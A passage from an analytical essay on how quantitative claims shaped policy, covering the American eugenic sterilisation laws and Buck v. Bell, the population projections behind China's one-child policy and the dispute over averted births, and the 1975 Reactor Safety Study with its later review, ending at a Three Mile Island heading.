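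The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings sent the committee written testimony against Laughlin's claims. In an article based partly on that testimony, he argued that the same genes could produce very different people in different conditions.

Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1924 anyway, which sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. It had already set nationality quotas in 1921, before Laughlin presented his prison figures, so those figures cannot explain why Congress wanted restriction. They may have made it easier for members to go further, or to describe a dislike of certain foreigners as a scientific conclusion.

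In 1924 Virginia passed a sterilisation act based on Laughlin's model. It covered people in state institutions with hereditary insanity, "idiocy, imbecility, feeble-mindedness or epilepsy". Officials chose to test the act in court with the case of Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in the state's colony for epileptics and the feeble-minded. She had become pregnant after her foster parents' nephew raped her. Laughlin gave written evidence that her alleged feeble-mindedness was hereditary, although he had never met her.

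In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization act in May 1927 with one dissent. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," wrote Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, meaning Buck, her mother and her daughter Vivian. Vivian, born in 1924, was still a baby when the trial court heard evidence about her mind. The justices ruled on whether the Constitution allowed the act and did not examine whether feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait. Other states could still use the act as a model without having to defend Goddard's evidence.

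### How slowly sterilisation would have worked

Even if Goddard had been right, sterilising everyone with the trait would have left most copies of the gene in the population, because most of them would have been in carriers without the trait.

Let q be the recessive form's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, a child inherits the recessive form from both parents with probability q² and from only one with probability 2q(1 − q). So if 1 person in 100 has the trait, q is 0.1 and 18 people in 100 are carriers.

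Now suppose that nobody with the trait has children. The next generation's parents are all either carriers, who pass the recessive gene to half their children, or people without it. The new frequency is

q₁ = q₀(1 − q₀) / [(1 − q₀)² + 2q₀(1 − q₀)] = q₀ / (1 + q₀)

Turning this upside down gives 1/q₁ = 1/q₀ + 1. Each generation adds 1 to 1/q, so after n generations

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + nq₀)

For the share of people affected to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 1/q has to rise from 10 to about 31.6, which takes about 22 generations. For the share to fall to 1 in 10,000, 1/q has to reach 100, which takes 90 generations from the same starting point.

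| People with the trait | Frequency of the gene | Carriers for each person with the trait | Generations from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 18 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 61 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32% | 630 | 306 |

The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a table of this kind in 1917, with advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) quotes Punnett's conclusion that if 3 Americans in 1,000 were feeble-minded, it would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years" to reduce that to 1 in 100,000. The formula gives just under 300 generations.

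Punnett was himself a eugenicist, and he concluded that the authorities should find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. He hoped this would be possible because carriers might show slight signs of the trait. Opponents of sterilisation still quoted his calculation. Punnett had taken both the figure of 3 in 1,000 and the recessive theory from the Harvard geneticist Edward East, who had relied on Goddard for the theory. The calculation was therefore an argument against the policy even if Goddard's theory was true, but it was not independent evidence for the theory.

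The young statistician R. A. Fisher replied in *The Eugenics Review* in 1924. Using Punnett's assumptions, he calculated that if 1 person in 100 had the trait, one generation of selection would reduce the gene's frequency, q, from 0.1 to about 0.091, and the share of people affected would fall by 17.4 per cent. After three generations it would have fallen by over 40 per cent. Starting from 3 in 1,000, Fisher put the first generation's fall at over 11 per cent, though the formula gives about 10. He and Punnett were describing the same curve, but Punnett had asked how long it would take to make the trait very rare, while Fisher asked how much difference sterilisation would make to the next generation.

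Fisher then disputed Punnett's assumptions. He argued that feeble-minded people tended to have children with one another and that all of those children would be affected, so preventing their births would reduce the trait faster than Punnett had calculated. Hardy (1908), who set out the mathematics of random mating, had warned that other mating patterns would give different results. Fisher was right about the direction of the effect, but Aylward and colleagues note that he relied on Goddard's data to argue that it was large. Fisher also thought that several genes were probably involved, which made it rash to treat feeble-mindedness as a single recessive trait.

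*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces the use of Fisher's 17 per cent figure in Britain. The Eugenics Society, which was campaigning for voluntary sterilisation, distributed thousands of copies of his article. In July 1930 its president called the figure "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". Fisher observed that by October most of the campaign committee were afraid to mention it. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold had objected that only about 1 in 20 certified "defectives" had parents who were also certified, so sterilisation could prevent at most 5 per cent of cases.

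Tredgold's observation also fit poorly with the recessive theory. If 1 person in 100 is affected, each of an affected child's two recessive genes has a 1 in 10 chance of coming from an affected parent. About 19 per cent of affected children should have at least one such parent (1 − 0.9²), and more if affected people tend to choose each other as partners. The gap gave doctors good reason to distrust the number, though it does not refute the theory, because some of the parents had probably escaped certification. The society removed the number from the next edition of its pamphlet, and Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

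### The science and the sterilisations

American geneticists withdrew their support gradually, and often privately at first. In 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan, a leading geneticist, resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify, but he gave this reason only in a letter to Davenport. Ten years later he publicly called it "extravagant" to claim a single Mendelian factor for a condition that nobody had properly defined.

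| Period | Scientists | Laws and sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–1914 | Goddard proposes the recessive theory (1912); Heron attacks the American evidence (1913) | Indiana passes a sterilisation law (1907); Laughlin publishes his plan (1914) |
| 1915–1923 | Morgan objects privately (1915); Punnett calculates that selection would be slow (1917) | Laughlin presents his prison figures to Congress (1922) |
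| 1924–1929 | Jennings (1924) and Morgan (1925) reject single-gene explanations in print | Congress passes the Immigration Act and Virginia its sterilisation act (1924); the Supreme Court decides *Buck v. Bell* (1927) |
| 1930–1939 | American neurologists call much of the research invalid (1936); Lionel Penrose's survey in Colchester, England, finds many different causes of mental disability (1938); the Eugenics Record Office loses its funding (1939) | North Carolina creates a Eugenics Board (1933) |
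| 1940 onwards | Penrose develops his account in *The Biology of Mental Defect* (1949) | The Supreme Court strikes down Oklahoma's law for sterilising habitual criminals but leaves *Buck* standing (1942); sterilisations continue in Virginia until 1979 |

Historians estimate that American states sterilised about 60,000 people under eugenic laws between 1907 and the 1960s, about two-thirds of them women. Virginia sterilised more than 7,000 people between 1924 and 1979, continuing for 54 years after Morgan published his criticism. North Carolina sterilised 7,686 people, a disproportionate number of them Black.

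The dates alone do not show that officials kept believing in Goddard's gene, although this looks like lock-in. A law can outlast its scientific justification because its supporters find another one. Aylward and McGuire describe such a change in Britain, where the Eugenics Society stopped promising to reduce mental deficiency after the defeat of 1931 and argued instead that poor people should have the same access to sterilisation as rich people. American officials who wanted to save money on institutions, or who thought some people unfit to be parents, could likewise have kept sterilising people without any theory of heredity.

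Advances in genetics were used to defend eugenics as well as to oppose it. Aylward and colleagues point out that Fisher used a more sophisticated account of heredity to defend sterilisation, and that Penrose later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue against it.

### Whom the law persuaded

Little evidence suggests that the laws made scientists more confident in the theory. Allen finds that published criticism increased noticeably after 1925, and suggests that the immigration debates and *Buck v. Bell* helped to provoke it by showing geneticists how politicians were using their subject. Many geneticists already had doubts. Jennings maintained that well-informed geneticists had abandoned the idea of one gene for each characteristic ten or fifteen years earlier. The laws probably led scientists to publish objections they had kept to themselves. Most of these critics did not stand to be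 harmed by the policy, so hostile scrutiny did not come only from its opponents.

Some of the theory's supporters changed their minds, including Goddard, who later retracted his claims about the strong genetic basis of mental ability. Davenport and Laughlin barely changed their views. Official recognition did not protect their institution, the Eugenics Record Office, for long. In 1923 the president of the Carnegie Institution, which funded it, asked several geneticists about the research at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. Visiting scientists criticised the office's records in the 1930s, and its funding stopped at the end of 1939. Allen thinks the criticism must have mattered, though Davenport had retired by then and Laughlin was ill.

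Public belief in the theory is harder to trace. High-school biology textbooks still included eugenic ideas in the 1940s and 1950s, and Allen doubts that the scientists' criticism had much effect on educated readers. But *The Kallikak Family* was popular long before *Buck v. Bell*, and Davenport and others had promoted eugenics widely in the press. People who believed the theory in 1930 may have learned it from any of these sources. Textbooks also show only what pupils were meant to learn.

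The effect on lawmakers is much clearer. Other states followed Virginia's act after the Supreme Court upheld it, and the ruling encouraged the British campaigners to draft their own bill. Germany's compulsory sterilisation law of 1933 closely resembled Laughlin's model law. The Court had ruled only that the Constitution permitted sterilisation, but legislators who wanted a sterilisation law could now cite Holmes's opinion instead of Goddard's research.

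## Population projections and China's one-child policy

In September 1980 China's leaders published an open letter in the newspapers, telling members of the Communist Party to have only one child and to get everyone else to do the same. By then a small group of scientists led by Song Jian, an expert on missile guidance, had calculated that China's population would grow from about 1 billion to about 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Women were already having slightly fewer than three, down from almost six ten years earlier.

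### From missile guidance to birth rates

Song worked in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine on course. In 1978 he went to a congress on automatic control in Helsinki. According to *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016), this was his first international conference, and it interested him in the computer modelling behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Marketplace (2010) summarised the report's warning: the earth would reach its limits within a century if population and consumption kept growing at the rates of the time. Western critics had widely attacked the modelling, but Song went home and applied similar techniques to China.

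A population model starts with the number of men and women at each age. For each year, the modeller makes the survivors a year older and adds the babies born, whose number depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children they have. Song used this standard method, but he also treated the birth rate as something a government could set, as an engineer sets the angle of a missile's fin. His group chose a population for 2080 and worked out which birth rate would produce it. They thought 700 million or fewer would be best, which meant quickly reducing families to about one child and keeping them there for decades.

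The population target was much less reliable than the arithmetic, because the number of people China could support in 2080 depended on a century of changes in farming, trade and technology that nobody could foresee. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily". The comparison with missiles also failed in practice because villagers, unlike a missile's fins, could evade instructions. They bribed officials for birth permits or left home until the baby was born.

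### How three births become 4 billion

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population replaces itself at about 2.1. The extra 0.1 is needed because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. At 3.0 births, each generation is 3.0 ÷ 2.1 = 1.43 times the size of the one before. With 28 years to a generation, a century contains about 3.6 generations, so 1 billion people become

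1 billion × 1.43^3.6 ≈ 3.6 billion

The rest of Song's 4 billion came from China's age structure. The country had so many children and teenagers in 1980 that, as they became parents, its population would have grown for decades even at 2.1 births per woman. Demographers call this momentum, and the table excludes it to show how much the projected population depends on the assumed number of births.

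| Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Population after a century, starting from 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.43 | 3.6 billion |
| 2.8 | 1.33 | 2.8 billion |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 1 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 300 million |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 70 million |

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) puts fertility at the end of the 1970s at 2.7 or 2.8 births per woman. Rounding 2.8 up to 3 adds about 800 million people to a population projection. Assuming that fertility would stop falling matters far more, because fertility had halved in ten years.

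There was a case for the assumption. Much of the fall in fertility came from a government campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which made couples marry later, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in towns or three in the countryside. Whyte and colleagues show that this campaign was already coercive. Local birth-planning workers tracked women's menstrual cycles and threatened to deny extra babies the household registration needed for ration coupons and schooling. Leaders could reasonably fear that couples would have more children if the pressure eased. Fertility did rise in 1981 and 1982, partly because a new marriage law had made it easier to marry young.

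A worried government could still have asked for several projections, including one in which the rules of the 1970s stayed in force. Liang Zhongtang, an early critic of the one-child limit, proposed in 1979 that couples should marry late and have two children, widely spaced. In 1985 the demographer John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that his plan could have met the government's target of keeping the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. Under the one-child policy, the population that year was about 1.25 billion.

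### Why the leaders listened

Deng Xiaoping had taken over a very poor country and wanted to raise income per person quickly. In 1979 a group of leading scientists told the government that it could meet its economic goals for 2000 only if the population stayed within 1.2 billion, and that this required one child per couple. White writes that their computer models used faulty and inadequate data. China did not hold its next census until 1982, two years after the open letter.

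Few people in China were in a position to object. Greenhalgh says in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished under Mao", while most defence scientists could keep working. During the Cultural Revolution, Premier Zhou Enlai had put Song on a list of scientists to be protected because they were needed for national defence. Song was also a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the founder of the missile programme and Mao's trusted science adviser. Song used his access to computers and senior politicians to dominate the debate among the demographers who remained.

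The leaders could see that Song was a brilliant engineer, and they seem to have taken this as evidence that he was right about population. This fits Cash and colleagues' observation that people judge credibility by proxy. Song's record in missile guidance was good evidence that he could do the mathematics, but little evidence that he could predict how many children Chinese couples would want in 2020.

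The projections also had the prestige of numbers, though Deng's government did not face hostile public hearings like those that led American dam-builders to rely on calculations. Its disputes were inside the party, where Marxists had long argued that a socialist country could not have too many people. Greenhalgh thinks "scientific decision-making" helped to break this deadlock.

### Whether Song's group took over the decision

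In *Just One Child* (2008), Greenhalgh argues that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked the population policymaking process". She had set out part of this argument in an earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), which traced the policy's core ideas to Western science, and in particular to the Club of Rome. She described the "population crisis", and the belief that one child per couple was "the only solution", as ideas that scientists had constructed and then presented as objective facts.

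Whyte and colleagues reply that the leadership began considering a one-child limit in 1978 because it wanted faster growth in income per person. In their account, after 1979 Song's projections gave the leaders a scientific-sounding justification for something they already wanted. They think Chen Muhua, the senior official in charge of birth planning, was critical in pushing for the limit, probably with Deng's support. Liang, who took part in the discussions of 1980, also thinks that Greenhalgh made too much of Song. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Whyte and colleagues rely on Greenhalgh's book for much of the story and admit that the historical record is "still unclear".

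The Chinese government had been enforcing limits on births since the early 1970s and was considering a one-child limit before it saw Song's figures, which suggests that the policy did not originate with them. American states had likewise begun sterilising people before Goddard published his theory. The timing also limits how much can be attributed to the Club of Rome. Zhou proposed a national target for population growth in 1965, after admiring Japan's success in lowering its birth rate, and *The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, a blog post on The Seneca Effect, questions whether the Chinese sought advice from Western scientists at all. Song probably did take his modelling, and some of his alarm, from the West, but the government already wanted fewer births when he presented his work.

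Greenhalgh's case is stronger on how strict the policy became. White puts the policy in the context of three decades of earlier debate but still concludes that Song's calculations convinced Deng that China could modernise only with a one-child limit. Without them, the leaders might have allowed more exceptions from the start. They began to do so in 1984, when they let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. By then officials had enforced the limit so harshly that doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. If the projections led the leaders to choose a near-universal limit over a looser one, they did enormous harm, even though China would have restricted births anyway. Too little is known about the leaders' private discussions to be sure.

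### The 400 million births

Officials later defended the policy by claiming that it had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace this estimate to a study that the national birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line from China's birth rate in 1950, 37.0 per 1,000 people, to the 1970 rate of 33.4. They extended the line to 1998, where it reached 28.4, and assumed that birth rates would have followed it without birth planning. The actual rate in 1998 was 15.6. They added up the difference in births for every year since 1970 and got 338 million.

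Over the next decade the estimate of prevented births grew to 400 million, and its starting date moved from 1970 to 1980. Whyte and colleagues object to both changes, but the larger number is easier to defend. By 1998 the method was adding about 16 million prevented births a year, so the total would have passed 400 million by about 2002. Moving the date was a much worse error, because it credited the one-child policy with preventing births that the campaign of the 1970s had prevented.

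The Chinese government's claim that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births carried considerable authority abroad. In 2014 *The Economist* ranked the policy fourth among the actions that had done most to slow greenhouse gas emissions, relying on a Chinese official's statement that used an earlier figure of 300 million. Opponents of the policy also cited the 400 million figure as a measure of the harm it had done.

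Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang, three demographers who wanted China to drop the one-child policy, compared the straight-line projection of China's birth rate with the average for 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits. By 1998 that average had fallen to 22.0 births per 1,000 people. Using it in place of the projection halves the gap between China's expected and actual birth rates for that year. China's economy had also grown faster than those of the other countries, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further than theirs even without the policy. Whyte and colleagues called the claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births "entirely bogus".

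Critics of the official count of averted births had not published a full estimate of their own. Goodkind (2017) produced one from their 16 comparison countries in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*. He calculated that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 if its fertility had followed the average of those countries from 1970, and 360 million more if it had followed Vietnam's. These totals count missing people, including the children and grandchildren of those who were never born, so they are not directly comparable with the official count. They suggest that birth planning since 1970 made China's population smaller by hundreds of millions.

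More controversially, Goodkind claimed that the one-child policy alone accounted for about 400 million of the 520 million. He estimated what the 1970s campaign would have achieved by itself and attributed the remainder to the one-child era. This amounts to assuming that, without the new policy, Chinese fertility would have returned in 1980 to the level of the comparison countries, 4.6 births per woman in his table.

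The dispute soon became bitter. *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017) reports that Wang and Cai called a rise in fertility to 4.6 births per woman "absurd", and that US fertility rose by less than half a birth between 1945 and 1946, at the start of the baby boom. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed a jump from 2.8 to 4.0 in a single year because China had lowered the marriage age and couples would have been making up for postponed births. Some rebound was likely, but both figures are hard to believe if the two-child rules had stayed in force. Goodkind considers Vietnam the best single country for comparison. On that comparison, everything China did from 1970 onwards averted 360 million people, so the one-child policy alone cannot have averted 400 million.

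Goodkind's argument about timing is stronger. Chinese fertility fell from 2.2 births per woman to about 1.5 in the 1990s, and most of the fall came soon after a 1991 decree that made local officials personally responsible for meeting birth targets. China's income was about $2,900 per person when fertility reached 1.5, while Taiwan's was more than $27,000 when it reached the same level in 2001. Goodkind concludes that without harsh enforcement most Chinese mothers would have had two children. Zhongwei Zhao, a demographer in Canberra, objected that women had been marrying and giving birth later since the mid-1990s without any government order, but this applies mainly to the years after the steepest part of the fall. Greenhalgh thought nobody could separate the effects of policy from those of social change.

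Wang called Goodkind's paper "morally irresponsible", fearing that others would use it to justify the policy, and he and Cai asked the journal *Demography* to withdraw it or release the reviewers' comments. In 2018 the journal published a critical comment by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) and a reply by Goodkind. Goodkind had accused his opponents of letting their campaign against the policy affect their science. The critics did want reform and had used their objections to the official number to argue for it, but they were right about the straight line.

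### What became of the projections

Song's standing rose after the government adopted his advice. He took charge of the State Science and Technology Commission in 1985 and joined the State Council, China's cabinet, a year later. The policy also outlasted the assumption behind his projection. Chinese fertility had fallen below replacement by the early 1990s, but the government reaffirmed the one-child limit in 2000 and made it law in 2001. Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, observe that China kept the policy longer than its creators had anticipated. Officials' incentives help to explain this lock-in. After the 1991 decree, an official who missed his target could lose his job even if everything else in his district was going well.

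The government had also helped to create the policy's most effective critics. From the late 1970s, the United Nations and foreign universities helped China train a new generation of demographers. White recounts that by the 1990s some of them were attacking the assumption that "fewer births is everything" and warning about an ageing population and a shortage of girls. They had the data and training that Song's opponents had lacked in 1980, but the government still took about twenty years to act on their advice.

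In 2013 China announced that couples could have a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, but only 700,000 had applied by the following August, according to ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014). From January 2016 all couples could have two children. In *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016), Wang, Gu and Cai wrote that the change had come at least a decade too late, and partly blamed academics who had "misinformed" policymakers. In 2021 the limit rose to three. The introduction to *China's Demographic Crisis and the Return to 400 Million* (Zhang) treats this as the formal turn from restricting births to encouraging them.

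Births in China continued to fall, reaching 7.92 million in 2025, 44 per cent of the number in 2016 and the lowest since the People's Republic began in 1949 (Taipei Times, 2026). Caixin Global's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026) reports 11.31 million deaths that year, which left the country with 3.39 million fewer people. The population had fallen for four years in a row. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that Chinese officials and academics are calling for better-coordinated policies to reverse the trend.

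These figures show that Song's projection was a poor guide to the future, but they do not refute it, because it was based on three births per woman, and Chinese women had stopped having three before he published it. Goodkind's calculations suggest that even if Chinese fertility had followed India's much slower decline from 1970, the population would have reached about 3.3 billion by 2060, still short of 4 billion. By 1980, Chinese fertility had already fallen below that path. The limits prevented some births, but they cannot explain why couples had so few children after the government lifted them. Goodkind suspects that two decades of harsh enforcement had changed how many children people wanted. If he is right, the policy is partly responsible for couples now choosing to have fewer children.

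The projections have lost most of their credibility among demographers. Whyte and colleagues call them pseudo-scientific, and Wang Feng has described the whole policy as "bad science combined with bad politics". Song did not change his mind. The columnist Matt Ridley writes that Song dismissed worries about China's ageing population as unfounded, and that reformers had sidelined him by 2011. Ridley is a fierce critic of the Club of Rome, which he blames for inspiring the policy. It is much harder to know whether the Chinese public ever believed the projections. Villagers who resisted the limit mostly did so because they needed sons to work the land and support them in old age, so their resistance does not show that they doubted the figures.

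Even without limits on births, China's population may now fall to the level Song wanted. Rossi (2026) reports in *From control to incentives* that United Nations estimates suggest it could fall below 1 billion by 2070. Zhang (2025) calculates in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* that it would drop to around 400 million after 2083 if birth and death rates stayed at their 2023 levels and nobody moved in or out. Song's figure for 2080, about ten times as large, came from the same kind of calculation, and neither figure is a forecast.

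## The 1975 estimate of nuclear reactor accidents in the United States

In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which most people called WASH-1400 after its document number. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the core of a typical reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million on the study.

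Rasmussen's team had less data to work from than Song Jian, who knew roughly how many children Chinese women were having. They had to estimate the frequency of an accident that had never happened in the kind of reactor they were studying. The NRC praised their estimate in 1975 and withdrew its support for it in January 1979, but over the next sixteen years it made their method a regular part of its work.

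### An older estimate that officials wanted to replace

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The AEC already had a 1957 estimate from Brookhaven National Laboratory that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that opponents of nuclear power quoted these figures constantly. Dixy Lee Ray, a later chairman of the AEC, called the Brookhaven study an "albatross around our necks".

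The AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but it had struggled to estimate the probability. In the 1960s one contractor estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. That limit was too high to be reassuring, because the AEC expected to license hundreds of reactors. Another estimate ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 quadrillion years. The AEC published neither estimate. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance that one would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called that figure "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

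By early 1972 the AEC was vulnerable, and Porter would expect officials in that position to turn to calculation. It had lost a court case over its environmental reviews, opponents were accusing it of silencing one of its own staff, and some members of Congress wanted to break it up. Congress also had to decide the future of the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what nuclear companies would pay after an accident. The AEC began the study to provide a basis for its advice on that law, according to the policy statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress as chairman of the NRC.

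Hanauer, who recruited Rasmussen, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen told him to expect "a significant lack of precision" in the result.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next. The emergency cooling either works or fails, and the building around the reactor either holds or leaks. Each possibility adds a branch, and the probability of following a path to its end is the product of the probabilities of the branches along it.

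Analysts estimate those probabilities with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. If the emergency cooling fails only when two pumps both fail, the analyst multiplies the pumps' probabilities of failure. If either of two faults would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. Engineers at Bell Labs had developed fault trees for the American missile programme in 1962. The method was very attractive because engineers could apply it to a system that had never failed, as long as parts such as pumps and valves had failed often enough to count.

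Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 that they expected to be running by about 1980. Their estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years meant one every 200 years, on average, across all 100 reactors. They calculated that most core melts would kill nobody, because the reactor building would hold back most of the radioactivity for some time and the rest would usually reach few people. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors combined, the same chance they gave for a meteorite killing that many.

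| Cause of death | An American's chance of dying from it in a year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The first four rows came from records of actual deaths, and the last came from the trees.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool it alone, and each fails once in 100 times operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 times.

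Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, a flood or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Such a cause strikes once in 1,000 times. The other nine-tenths of the failures are still independent, so the chance that both pumps fail is

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

or about 1 in 1,000. A modest share of common failures has made the loss of both pumps about ten times as likely.

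Adding a third pump makes the error larger. An analyst who assumes the pumps fail independently would now calculate a failure rate of 1 in a million, but if the shared cause disables all three, the true rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Because safety engineers rely on spare equipment, underestimating shared causes produces the largest errors for the systems with the lowest calculated failure rates.

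A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart. According to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), after five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves. Their only remaining source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small to keep the reactor cool for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

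### What the public heard

The NRC published the final study seven months after the fire. In its press release, the agency called the work "soundly based and impressive" and said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Rasmussen's summary had made that comparison only for accidents that killed large numbers of people.

The summary's comparisons also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people this way. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group opposed to nuclear power, lists the study's other worst-case figures, including 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. The summary did discuss cancers, but mainly to point out that doctors would struggle to detect the increase among the many cancers people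 get anyway, which may be true but does not reduce the number of deaths.

The summary disclaimed any judgement on whether the risk was acceptable, but its comparison with meteorites clearly suggested that it was. In its own history of the episode, the NRC concedes that the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". The caveats therefore began to disappear within the study itself, although its director had expected an imprecise answer. This fits poorly with MacKenzie's certainty trough, which predicts that the people who did the calculations would be more doubtful than the officials who used them.

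Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975, two months after the study appeared. The study may have helped the extension pass, but Congress had already extended the law once without it.

### What the Lewis review found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the Commission appointed a panel of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The panel included critics and defenders of the study, and people who had taken no part in the argument.

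The panel reported in September 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound. It called the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture available of the chances of a reactor accident. It wanted the NRC to use the study's methods more, particularly for comparing dangers. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use them to show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone could establish.

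The panel had little confidence in the study's absolute probabilities. Rasmussen's team had estimated that these could be too high or too low by a factor of five. The panel was certain that the possible error was larger, but could not calculate by how much.

Their clearest example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to work. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. The team's lowest estimate treated the rods as independent, which gave 1 in a trillion for all three. Their highest assumed that once in every 100 failures of a single rod, the others would fail too, which gave 1 in a million. They then multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root:

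√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues objected that the lowest estimate was absurd and that nothing justified this way of averaging. An ordinary average of the same two estimates is about 1 in 2 million, some 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote.

Yet the error in the estimate for the whole shutdown system seems to have been much smaller than a factor of 500, though still serious. After a test at a German reactor found its shutdown system out of order, NRC staff used operating experience to estimate how often such systems failed. The panel converted this estimate into a chance of failure in an emergency and got a figure four or five times that of Rasmussen's team.

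The team had also analysed the Browns Ferry fire badly. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air. The team treated the failure as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that it would have happened sooner. The panel observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next.

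Other mistakes made reactors look more dangerous. The team had raised the estimated risk by adjusting some probabilities in a way the panel called "plain wrong". It had also given too little credit to people like the Browns Ferry operators, who improvised well in an emergency. Because there were errors in both directions, the panel could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* sets the panel's conclusions beside those of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. It argues, with much more confidence than the panel thought the evidence allowed, that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

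Few outsiders had been able to check any of this. The full report was nearly a foot thick and hard to follow, and the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

### The withdrawal of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. In the same statement it supported wider use of the study's method.

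The Commission then tried to undo the effects of its earlier praise. Hendrie told Congress that staff were to send the panel's report to everyone known to have received the study, and in future to hand out the summary only with the panel's criticism attached. Staff were also to review past licensing decisions to see how far they had relied on the study's numbers. They could still use the numbers to compare two designs, but not as the main basis for any decision.

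Government bodies rarely withdraw their support for a forecast so openly and before events have tested it. The study's opponents had a strong interest in discrediting it, but the Commission withdrew its support only after a review by a panel that also included the study's defenders. The episode is good evidence that the headline number lost authority inside the NRC. It is much weaker evidence about the public, who had the more alarming accident at Three Mile Island to think about ten weeks later.

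### Three Mile Island

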